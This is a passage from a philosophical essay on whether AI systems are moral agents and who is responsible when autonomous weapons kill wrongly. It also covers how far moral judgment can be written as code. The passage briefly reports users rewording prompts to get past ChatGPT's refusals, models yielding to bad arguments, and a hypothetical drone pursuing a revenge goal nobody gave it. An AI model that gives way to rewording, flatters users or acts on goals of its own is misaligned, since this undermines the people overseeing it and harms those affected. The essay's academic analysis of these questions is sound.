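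In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, the Oxford thesis that Véliz helped to supervise, Semler (2025) defends a version of Johnson's claim for language models. She thinks that a machine without feelings could be a moral agent, but concludes that current ones are not. She uses Daniel Dennett's idea that a thing has beliefs and desires if describing it that way explains its behaviour well. Being able to describe it that way isn't enough, since anyone can say that a volcano wants to spew lava. She argues that the description explains too little of ChatGPT's behaviour, because its apparent beliefs and desires don't stay the same for long enough.

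Semler sees no evidence that ChatGPT has a fairly settled set of wishes. An actor plays characters who want different things, but her interviews reveal such wishes behind the parts. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a language model need not settle on one. If the user has it produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Users have also found wordings that get ChatGPT to produce material it had refused to produce.

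Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose argument Semler discusses, think that intentions are the easiest way to explain some of ChatGPT's behaviour. When a user asked it to invent a new name for a historical figure, it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" and then gave facts about Marion Starlight that were true of Robespierre. They suggest that it intended both names to refer to the same man. Semler replies that the model was predicting likely words from the conversation so far, but both explanations might be true. A surgeon intends to make a cut even though her neurons explain why her hand moves. Semler also warns against dismissing a capacity just because someone can describe it in smaller parts, so her argument depends mainly on instability.

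Instability is a matter of degree. People also contradict themselves and give in to pressure, and someone who can be talked into anything is still to blame for what they agree to do. Semler answers that people's lapses are exceptions to otherwise steady beliefs, and that the chatbots she studied did not show such steadiness. Engineers could make chatbots' beliefs steadier. Two other philosophers have suggested that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Semler finds this implausible, and even if it were true, it would do little to make chatbots moral agents, because an agent that made a promise in one conversation would not exist in the next to keep it.

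Having steady goals is also different from having goals of one's own. Spiegel (2024) writes in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that most philosophers deny that AI systems can bear moral responsibility because people set the systems' goals from outside. The case of the daughter whose parents chose her genes and teachers suggests that a goal can come from outside and still be one's own. It matters more whether the system can assess its goals.

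Some machines clearly can assess means. Patrick Butlin, whose view Semler describes, argues that certain systems act for reasons in a minimal sense. These systems learn by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward, and they predict the consequences of each possible move several steps ahead. Facts about those consequences can then count for or against the move. A chess program of this kind has a reason to give up a knight if the sacrifice leads to mate, but it cannot assess whether winning is worthwhile. A soldier ordered to take a bridge also gets his goal from someone else, but he can ask whether the bridge is worth the lives of the people who live beside it.

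### Sensitivity to moral reasons

A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around people's feet does what morality requires, but it steers around chair legs in the same way. Semler grants that chatbots do better, since they can notice a moral problem while working on another task, such as when a user asking for help with code mentions that it is for breaking into a website. But she doubts that they treat the problem as a *moral* reason to refuse.

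Her doubt comes from how companies train them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank a model's possible answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If the people had preferred sexist answers, the chatbot would have learned to give them. Semler therefore compares the chatbot to a man whose selfish reason happens to favour the right act. He keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him if he told it.

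The comparison may confuse how the model got its habits with why it acts now. The man is thinking about the women's reaction as he decides. A finished model receives no score for its answer to a user, and it may or may not represent what a rater would think. Parents also train children with praise and scolding. A girl raised by a kind family might have grown up cruel in a cruel one, but it doesn't follow that she is kind only to win approval.

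Semler anticipates the example of children, who she says learn to reflect on moral principles as they grow up. She says that systems trained on patterns and rankings do not seem able to acquire this ability. If she is right, the important evidence would be whether a model can criticize something it learned in training, using a reason its trainers did not supply. This is hard to test because a model has read so much moral argument that almost any criticism it makes could have come from there.

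### Experiments on moral reasoning

In an experiment that Semler reviews, Tanmay and colleagues (2023) gave language models the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to measure moral development. Test-takers read a dilemma, decide what should happen, rate a list of considerations and pick the four most important. The researchers reported that GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students, while ChatGPT, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 scored about as well as an average adult. Semler objects that the models had probably been trained on text about the theory behind the test, and that the new dilemmas resembled familiar ones. Choosing the right consideration from a list also doesn't show that the consideration led the model to its decision.

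In another experiment, from 2024, people compared a language model's moral judgments with those of other people and rated the model's higher in quality. Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested how closely models match people on tasks from moral and legal psychology. The models' answers often correlated strongly with people's, and mostly the same factors explained both, but the models also differed from people in systematic ways. Answers can correlate strongly and still differ systematically. For example, two judges might rank a hundred burglaries in the same order of seriousness while one hands out sentences twice as long.

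Agreement is worth less if it depends on how a question is worded. Semler cites studies in which a model's answer changed a great deal when the question was altered but its meaning stayed the same. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) asked models difficult questions and then argued against their correct answers. The models often gave way to invalid objections. The questions were not specifically moral, but the result matters for the claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. It shows a different failure to respond to reasons, since people could persuade these models with bad arguments.

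All these experiments measured what models say. A model that condemns lying may still lie when that would finish its task sooner, and for an agent that can run programs and send messages, actions matter more than statements. The experiment in Semler's review that comes closest to testing conduct is from 2022. A language model scored how immoral each possible move in a video game was, and a second system played the game while avoiding moves with bad scores, which made it behave better. This shows that engineers can use one system's moral judgments to control another's conduct, but not that either system acted on its own judgment.

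Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models, which companies have since replaced. Semler also argues that language models lack moral understanding because they failed at long multiplication, two-step inference and difficult planning problems. She uses Alison Hills's standard, by which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. That standard doesn't exclude machines, so the objection applies only to models that fail in these ways, and tests on old models can't show whether new ones do.

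### Answering for what it did

Someone accountable for an act must be able to explain and justify it when asked. A language model can produce a justification in seconds, and may do so more articulately than the soldier or driver it replaces. But even a good justification may not be the real reason for the act. For example, a model's stated reason for refusing a request might be to protect a child, when a single word in the request actually caused the refusal.

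Semler acknowledges that people also make up reasons after the fact. She thinks the comparison is unfair, though, because people give plenty of other evidence that moral reasons guide them, while the models' explanations are themselves in doubt. The Jacobian lens might help here. If it works as described, an investigator could check whether the concept of a child was active when the model refused, which no court can do with a human witness. But the lens finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so it could miss an influence that the model has no words for.

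Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be mere staging, because freedom means nothing to it. But a system can explain itself without being punishable, just as a dying surgeon can explain a fatal mistake although he will never be punished for it. A more serious problem is that answering for a mistake normally includes learning from it. Semler notes that when instructions improve a model's reasoning in one conversation, the improvement is gone in the next. The model could therefore apologise for a mistake, sincerely if it can be sincere at all, and then repeat it with the next person.

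In her thesis, Semler separates two kinds of moral agent. *Deontic* moral agents can do wrong, while *responsible* moral agents can also be fairly held responsible for it. A future AI system might become a deontic moral agent before it became a responsible one. Defenders of the role premise would then have to say which kind should decide whom to kill or imprison. Those who care mainly about accountability would presumably want a responsible moral agent.

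The status premise, that AI is not a moral agent, is probably true of today's language models on most accounts that require more than outward behaviour. But engineers are trying to fix the models' instability, weak reasoning and unreliable explanations. Better answers, however, would not prove that a system felt anything. Anyone who expects the premise to stay true however well machines reason therefore has to rely on an argument like Véliz's and show that moral agency requires feeling.

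### How far people see AI as a moral agent

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each person saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of the 26. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how morally wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

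People rated a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software higher for moral agency than the other AI systems, about level with a chimpanzee and below a corporation and an adult. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, highest among the AI systems for planning and self-control, but fairly low for moral agency.

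The ratings for the Tesla and Cicero don't fit the idea that people were judging moral understanding. The Tesla is no better than Cicero at weighing reasons, but it can run someone over. Some people may have answered the first question by thinking about how bad the harm would be rather than whether the car could do wrong.

Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and concluded that people see machines as having "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency. These judgements vary with how human the machine's behaviour seems, the observer's age and culture, and the setting, such as a military one. Engineers could make people see a robot as more of a moral agent by giving it a friendlier face, without changing how it makes decisions. People also see purposes where there are none. Semler cites a classic experiment in which viewers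 of a simple film said that a moving triangle was running away from some circles.

Someone might reply that moral agency depends on social practice, so a machine becomes a moral agent when enough people treat it as one. But a practice can rest on a false belief. People used to explain storms and volcanoes by the intentions of gods or of the storms themselves, as Semler points out, and stopped when they learned more about the weather and the earth. If people blame a car because they think it understood the danger, engineers can show them that it did not.

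People's beliefs about AI systems still have consequences. Ladak and colleagues warn that if people came to see a chatbot or a self-driving car as similar to a corporation, they might blame the system for a harm and overlook the company that built it.

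## Who is responsible when a machine decides

When a weapon kills the wrong person or a court jails an innocent one, people expect someone to be held responsible. Many objectors use this expectation to defend the role premise. They hold that only moral agents can be responsible for a grave harm, so only moral agents should make decisions that risk one. If a machine that cannot be responsible makes the decision, there may be nobody responsible for the harm.

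### The responsibility gap

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as the manual describes. A crane driver who lowers a load onto a colleague is responsible for the injury. If she maintained the crane properly and the brake fails, she is not responsible, because she could not control what the crane did, and people turn to the manufacturer instead. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Society could stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face what he called a responsibility gap.

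A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, point out that this differs from not knowing who is responsible, as when someone steps in chewing gum and whoever dropped it has left, because in a responsibility gap even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible. It also differs from having too many people to blame. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, one man had left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had made mistakes too. Several people were responsible, though it was hard to work out each person's share.

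Matthias later described the problem more broadly. He told The Irish Times (2023) that society can't close the gap without confronting big technology firms, such as Apple, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". But if people could fairly blame a company and it escapes because it is powerful, the law has failed to reach a responsible party, which is not a gap in his original sense.

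### Who answers for a mistaken strike

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons because they create a gap in responsibility. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and that neither the programmers of an autonomous weapon, nor the commander who sends it out, nor the weapon itself can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

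Sparrow gives several reasons for his condition on just wars. The least we owe an enemy, he thinks, is that someone accept responsibility for killing him, because otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". The dead man's relatives have a right to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. And if nobody could be responsible for a war crime, courts could not prosecute it, and armies would have less cause to hold back. (Sparrow's later argument, which *Robots and Respect* (2016) disputes, is about whether these weapons show respect for enemy soldiers.)

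Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death. His condition rules out a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

In Sparrow's example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He stipulates that the aircraft made no mistake. A mistaken strike is a harder test of the argument, because soldiers make mistakes too. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone into a valley to destroy rocket launchers. The drone has learned on earlier missions that launchers often stand under tarpaulins at the edges of fields. It finds a lorry under a tarpaulin and bombs it. The lorry was carrying irrigation pipes, and the strike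 kills its owner, a farmer.

The programmers would be to blame if they had skipped their tests. But if they tested the drone thoroughly and warned the army that it sometimes confuses vehicles, Sparrow thinks the army takes over the responsibility by using it anyway. The programmers also never told the drone to look for tarpaulins. As a machine learns more from experience, he argues, its makers can predict and control less of what it does. Eventually, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Unlike parents, though, the programmers could have delivered a drone that stopped learning once they had tested it. They are responsible for choosing not to, even if they aren't responsible for what happened to the lorry.

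Sparrow admits that armies already have a rule for unpredictable weapons. A commander who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for any deaths they cause. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow says, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible.

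Sparrow says that a fully autonomous agent acts on goals that it has, in some sense, chosen. The drone had no such goals. It bombed the lorry because the commander had told it to destroy launchers and it mistook the lorry for one, which makes it more like a stray shell than a disobedient soldier. The commander in Sparrow's example has a better excuse, because the aircraft may have bombed the soldiers to avenge other robots, a goal that nobody gave it. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons. His argument therefore applies mainly to machines with goals of their own, and such machines may not exist yet if Semler is right that even chatbots have no settled wishes.

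That leaves the drone itself. The army could scrap it or retrain it, but Sparrow denies that this would be punishment, because the drone would not suffer. He thinks that something can't be responsible if it can't be punished. Sparrow says it would be unfair to blame the commander anyway, but that blaming nobody would be unfair to the people the drone kills.

### Child soldiers and learner drivers

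Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers make decisions that their adult commanders do not fully control, but the children do not understand the moral side of killing well enough to be responsible for it. He thinks machines will soon be in the same position, too independent for anyone else to be responsible for their actions but not capable enough to be responsible themselves.

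Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that child soldiers do not create a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out, because they armed the children and led them into actions where unjust killings were likely. It is negligent to give a task to someone who lacks the skill and moral competence for it. If a man lets a learner drive off alone in his car, he is still at fault even if she can nearly drive.

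They accept that a gap in responsibility can arise when nobody has handed over a task. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But an army that launches an autonomous weapon has armed it and sent it to kill, so the army is more like Kony than like the boys' parents.

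This reply is strongest when the weapon performs badly. Arming a child is negligent partly because the child will probably use the weapon badly. If the drone had passed every test and made fewer mistakes than human pilots, the commander would not have been negligent in sending it into the valley, and the comparison with Kony would give no reason to blame him for the farmer's death. Simpson and Müller agree that nobody would be to blame for some deaths, but they deny that this makes the weapons impermissible.

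### How much risk is tolerable

Simpson and Müller compare weapons with other things that engineers build. A bridge has to withstand certain loads and weather but not every possible flood, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. They call the reliability a system must achieve its *tolerance level*. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame.

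They also separate blame from responsibility. Suppose regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in a thousand, and the drug stays within that limit. The company that sells it has done nothing wrong, so nobody should blame it for a patient's hallucinations. But it sold a product that it knew could do harm, so it is responsible and may owe the patient compensation.

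In war, governments would set the tolerance level for autonomous weapons, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only in the conditions the government had approved. If the commander had sent the drone into a crowded town when it was approved only for open country, he would be to blame for the people it killed there. If everyone had done their job and the drone still bombed the farmer's lorry, nobody would be to blame.

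Any tolerance level short of perfection exposes some civilians to a risk they never agreed to. To show when this is fair, Simpson and Müller compare policies for protecting 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. They take policies E and F from the philosopher James Lenman and add G themselves.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
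| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if the government did nothing, which would be hard to justify to any of them. G also treats people unequally, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G. The soldiers they replace would face no risk, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they would from human soldiers.

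They therefore require autonomous weapons to put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as the technology allows. If a simple software change would have stopped the drone from bombing vehicles it couldn't clearly identify, the army should have made that change first. A weapon that meets both conditions may still be impermissible, for example if it makes countries more willing to go to war.

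The comparison with G holds only if nobody's risk goes up. But a drone could halve the number of civilians who die in the valley while making it more dangerous to keep a lorry under a tarpaulin. For lorry owners, the drone would be like policy F. Simpson and Müller accept that any such risk must be justifiable to each person who faces it, so a government would have to check whether some groups of civilians were worse off, as well as comparing the average risk.

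Sparrow could object that the farmer's family still has nobody to hold responsible. But on Simpson and Müller's account, the army would be responsible for the farmer's death in the way the drug company is for the hallucinations. It could tell the family who approved the drone, how often it made mistakes and why the army used it. No one could give them a person's reasons for killing him, because no person made that decision. A pilot who made the same mistake could at least have explained what he thought he saw, though he would not have been to blame either if the mistake was reasonable.

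### Foreseeing the harm or accepting it in advance

Lauwaert and Oimann think that people can be responsible for things they can't control. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he knew that he might have one and drove anyway. A commander likewise doesn't know which civilian an autonomous weapon might kill, but he knows, or should have found out, that it might kill one. Lauwaert and Oimann therefore hold him responsible, although they accept that there may be nobody responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

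The driver is an easy case because he should not have been driving. A surgeon may also know that one patient in a hundred dies during an operation. If she operates carefully on someone who needs it and he dies, she is not to blame, even though she foresaw that he might. She should still explain to his family what happened. If using the drone was the safest option for civilians, the commander is in the same position as the surgeon. Because he foresaw the risk, he has to justify taking it, but he may be able to do so.

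Responsibility can also be partial. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a soldier who tells a drone to search for a terror suspect, checks what it finds and orders it to fire. The drone has found the wrong man because of a manufacturing defect. They think the soldier is responsible for the man's death, but less so than if he had shot him with a pistol, because he relied on the drone's information. Keeping a person in charge of each strike therefore doesn't guarantee that the person is fully responsible for it.

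Another proposal is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

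Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to blame an officer for what he could not control would be weaker if a general had agreed in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon did, and had been free to refuse. By agreeing, she could take on a duty to investigate each death, apologise, pay compensation and resign if the weapon proved dangerous. But it's less clear that she could take on guilt. A mother can pay her son's fine for assault, but she can't become guilty of the assault by agreeing to. If the general had done nothing wrong, sending her to prison for the farmer's death would still be unjust, even if she had agreed to it in writing.

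### Punishing a machine

Sparrow considers whether an army could punish a machine by docking its pay, if it earned wages, or by locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity. People would also have to feel that they had wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent. He doesn't claim that every guilty person can be punished. A murderer who dies before his trial is still guilty, because it would have made sense to punish him.

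The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy without feeling pain. It describes a state called "machine guilt", which would represent that the robot had done wrong and how seriously. When people criticised the robot, this state would make it revise its judgments about what to do. For example, if a drone bombed a covered lorry and killed a farmer, officers would tell the drone what it had done, and it would become less ready to bomb covered lorries.

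That could save lives, but it is hard to distinguish from a repair. A carmaker that recalls a model with faulty brakes is not punishing the cars. Lauwaert and Oimann think that a repair may be enough if the purpose of punishment is to prevent further harm. They add that punishment can also affirm the worth of the victim. A funeral can do that too, but it does the same for people who die in their sleep, so it doesn't condemn the killing. The lack of condemnation is a more serious loss for the soldiers who were trying to surrender than for the farmer, because nobody had meant to kill a civilian in the valley.

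People may want to punish something all the same. According to The Gradient, the philosopher John Danaher worries that if robots seem not to deserve punishment, people will look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer. The Gradient's answer is that people may be willing to blame the robot. In an experiment from 2012, people had to find seven objects while a robot called Robovie kept count. Everyone found at least seven, but the robot insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of them held it at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. This suggests that blaming a robot might satisfy people, but not that the robot would deserve it. (The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the people who really deserved the blame were in another room.)

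Sparrow's link between responsibility and punishment is also open to question. He says that relatives of someone killed should be able to learn who was responsible and why, and a machine could truthfully explain its reasons without being able to suffer. But the relatives may not want an explanation from something that can't regret the death. If they want remorse, and remorse requires suffering, then Sparrow is right to require the ability to suffer, which leads to a different objection to using such a machine.

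### A machine that could be responsible

In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (2023), István Zárdai argues that armies should not use autonomous machines, whether or not the machines can be responsible. A machine whose capacities are not very similar to a human's cannot make moral judgments as people do or properly be held responsible, so it should not decide whom to kill. A machine with very similar capacities could be responsible, but it would be cruel to create it only to kill and be killed. Sparrow had noticed part of this problem. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but if the robots were moral persons, people should care as much about losing them as about losing human soldiers.

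Michael Robillard's *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025) starts from a similar choice but reaches a different conclusion. Robillard argues that if a weapon is a real decision-maker, it is responsible for its own decisions and has rights, or at least interests that people should care about. If it isn't, the people who designed and used it are responsible. He concludes that neither case leaves a gap in responsibility. He believes no AI system will ever be conscious, so he expects responsibility always to fall on people.

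Robillard's argument does not account for child soldiers, who make real decisions and have rights but are not fully responsible. A machine could be in the same position. To show that there is no responsibility gap in such cases, he would need Simpson and Müller's further claim that whoever armed and sent the child or machine is responsible for what that child or machine does. His argument also allows for accidents that are nobody's fault, though he doesn't think these are unique to autonomous weapons.

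Both philosophers assume that anything fit to be responsible would also have moral claims of its own. This follows if responsibility requires suffering, as Sparrow thinks, because anything that can suffer is a moral patient, but it doesn't follow otherwise. Erskine holds that a state can do wrong although nobody owes it anything for its own sake, and the robots described in The Gradient would be blameworthy without being moral patients. So anyone who says that a machine can't be responsible *because* it can't suffer must accept the cruelty objection if machines ever can, though the objection can be rejected by those who think a machine could be responsible without feeling anything.

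If a machine did have claims of its own, people would still have to ask whether building it for war would violate them. Human soldiers have claims too, and many of them volunteer. An army might let each machine choose whether to fight, but the machine's makers could have designed it to say yes. The case of the generous daughter, whose parents chose her genes and teachers, suggests that the choice could still be the machine's own. But suppose a couple had a child only so that she would one day die for their country, and raised her to want that. Even if she enlisted gladly at eighteen, they seem to have wronged her. This supports Zárdai's objection to making such a machine, but it doesn't show that every machine with claims of its own would have to stay out of war, since one built for some other purpose might decide to enlist.

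### Whether the victim is wronged

People usually think that violating someone's right means failing in a duty to that person. If the drone isn't a moral agent, it has no duties to fail in, so it is unclear whether it violated the farmer's right not to be killed. The philosopher Linda Eggert calls this problem *agency without duties*, because the machine acts fairly independently but has no moral duties.

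One answer is that the farmer was merely unlucky, like someone whom lightning strikes. Eggert rejects this because he had a right not to be killed, and his death should have moral consequences, such as a duty to compensate his family. Another answer draws on Judith Thomson, who thought that a thing can violate rights without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger is under any moral constraint, so neither can violate a right. Engineers could also program the drone to behave *as if* it had duties, but Eggert thinks this falls short because the drone would not know that it was under a duty or care about getting the decision right. (She calls these abilities moral receptiveness.)

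The duty may be easier to find among the people who used the drone. Eggert considers this, but worries that some machines may act so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a person who failed in a duty. That would be unusual for a weapon, because someone has to send it out. If the army exposed the farmer to a risk it could not justify, the army wronged him, whether or not the drone was a moral agent.

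Even if the risk was justified, the farmer may have been more than unlucky. Simpson and Müller use Thomson's distinction between *violating* a right and *infringing* it, which means acting against it with sufficient justification. A man who breaks his neighbour's window to put out a fire infringes her right to her property. He did nothing wrong, but he should probably pay for the glass. For a similar reason, the army could owe the farmer's family compensation even if the drone has no duties of its own.

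Eggert also points out that compensation, unlike punishment, doesn't require anyone to be morally responsible. People can owe compensation because they caused a harm or benefited from an injustice, and it can still be due after the wrongdoer has died. She thinks putting wrongs right has value in itself, and that it is better for this duty to fall on whoever did the wrong than on whoever can afford to pay. So if machines make this harder, that is a moral reason against using them, even if they kill fewer people.

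Eggert leaves open how much weight this reason has, and thinks it may vary from case to case. But she says that preventing violations of people's rights must matter more than redressing them. She thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more deaths just so that there were wrongdoers to compensate the victims. The commander described earlier can take a position with soldiers, who would kill forty civilians by mistake, or with autonomous weapons, which would kill twenty-five. Using soldiers so that somebody could be blamed would be hard to justify to the fifteen extra victims.

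However, Eggert notes that machines can change who dies as well as how many, so some of the twenty-five people the weapons killed might have survived an attack by soldiers, even though soldiers would have killed forty. Their families could fairly say that the lower total did them no good. The state could compensate them without finding anyone to blame, but it could not offer them a trial. But if the soldiers' mistakes would have been reasonable, the families of the forty would not have had a trial either.

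## Moral judgment and acting for moral reasons

Some people would object to the way a weapon chooses whom to kill even if a general agreed to answer for every death it caused. Purves and colleagues defend this objection by arguing that machines cannot exercise moral judgment, and that they cannot act for moral reasons even when they choose correctly. Both arguments are meant to hold however much technology improves. They concern weapons with narrow abilities, which could not play chess or diagnose an illness but might choose targets in ways that puzzle even their makers.

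### Whether morality can be written down

Something is *codifiable* if people could write it out completely as rules that a person or machine could follow without further judgment. Long division is codifiable. In the codifiability argument below, the first three steps roughly follow the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and the last two apply them to war.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
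2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.
4. Deciding whom to kill in war calls for moral judgment.
5. So there is a moral reason not to let machines decide whom to kill.

Suppose an army tries to write a rule for sentries at a checkpoint. If the rule is "Fire on anyone who approaches with a weapon", a sentry would shoot a man holding out his rifle by the barrel to hand it in, so the army adds an exception for people who are surrendering. An attacker then pretends to surrender to get close, so the army has to add an exception to the exception. The next person to pretend is a twelve-year-old boy whose family the attackers are holding hostage. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that such exceptions never run out. However subtle the code, he thought, someone who applied it mechanically would sometimes do what we can see is wrong.

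Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgment depends on general principles. On his view, known as moral particularism, people judge each case by its own details, and a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may not do so in another. For example, a promise is usually a reason to keep it, but a promise to help a friend beat up his brother may give no reason to do so.

Step 2 does not depend on particularism, because many philosophers who believe in general principles also think people need judgment to apply them. Brad Hooker holds that morality consists of the rules that would have the best results, but that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and sensitivity. Before testing whether an act is permissible, a follower of Kant has to decide how to describe it, for example whether to describe a shot as "shooting an enemy soldier" or "shooting a man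 in his sleep".

Kevin Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, finds similar difficulties in the laws of war. One treaty rule requires forces fighting at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and what it requires depends almost entirely on what counts as reasonable. Rules also depend on one another. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In some campaigns against insurgents, however, orders have allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked cars that appeared to be giving medical care. The cars had no legal protection, and fighters often used such cars to recover weapons, but the people in them may have been the ones the Conventions were meant to help. A soldier therefore has to understand the purpose of the rules as well as their wording.

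### Machines that learn from examples

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Purves and his co-authors spend little time on step 1, because they think it fairly obvious that programmers have to give a robot step-by-step instructions. But programmers can instead give a machine examples and let it find the pattern. Nobody has written out all the rules of English, yet language models learned to write good English from text. A weapon might likewise learn from thousands of soldiers' decisions about whether to fire, including ones the soldiers could not fully explain.

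A defender of step 1 could reply that the trained system still runs on code. It does, but that code specifies how to multiply and add numbers, not how to treat people who surrender. If "codifiable" means that people could write the moral rules down and understand them, a machine may be able to judge well without codifiable rules, and step 1 is doubtful. If it means that some set of instructions, however long and unreadable, would produce good judgments, step 1 is plausible but step 2 is much harder to defend. McDowell's argument is about codes that people draw up. It doesn't rule out a mechanical process that produces good judgments, and some philosophers think the human brain is one.

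Purves and colleagues also rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human skill involves tacit knowledge that no list of instructions could reproduce. This is a good objection to a program made of explicit rules but a weaker one to a system that learns a skill from examples. Purves and colleagues leave open whether moral judgment requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts until they fit together. If it requires consciousness, whether it can be codified no longer matters, and the argument becomes much like Véliz's claim that a moral agent has to feel.

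Schieman has a different worry about learning, which is that one can *comply* with a rule without *following* it. When he types in his office with his shoes on, he complies with a possible rule that people must wear shoes at the computer, but no such rule guides him. Similarly, a weapon that learned from lawful attacks might comply with the ban on targeting civilians without having learned that ban. If every civilian in its training examples was unarmed, it might have learned to spare unarmed people instead, and it would then shoot a shepherd who carried a rifle to protect his flock. Since people cannot easily read what a trained network has learned, they might discover the error only after the shooting.

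Schieman adds that learned systems cope with cases similar to their training but struggle with new ones. He wrote this by early 2024, about the systems of that time, and he allows that new abilities may emerge as networks grow. The problem of the shepherd depends less on which systems he had in mind, but it concerns reliability. A recruit can also finish training with a mistaken idea of the rule, and his officers may not discover the mistake until he acts on it.

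The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but he distrusts learned systems. Don Howard, who teaches robot ethics, describes their disagreement in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. Arkin objects that a learned system cannot give a moral justification for its choices and that its operator cannot reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are often rationalisations after the fact. He wants to add learning to Arkin's rules, so that a machine would acquire moral habits somewhat as children do. Engineers may therefore have to choose between rules they can check, which will not cover every case, and learned judgment that covers more cases but is hard to check.

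Jenkins and Purves, two of the three philosophers behind the codifiability argument, later defended a more modest claim. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), they argue that it will be seriously difficult to program machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious. Machines without minds like ours would lack abilities such as empathy, which people use in moral decisions. If machines did have such minds, they might have moral standing, and it would then be questionable to create them to do our bidding. But engineers might overcome this difficulty, so the argument would not show that machines can never judge well.

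### Empirical, practical and moral mistakes

A machine without moral judgment might still kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do. To assess this, Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. An *empirical* mistake gets the facts wrong, as when the drone in the valley mistook the farmer's pipes for a rocket launcher. A *practical* mistake carries out a sound decision badly, for example by firing two seconds late, when a bus has come round the corner. A *moral* mistake is a wrong choice made with the facts right, such as bombing a minor supply depot while knowing that thirty children are in the school next door.

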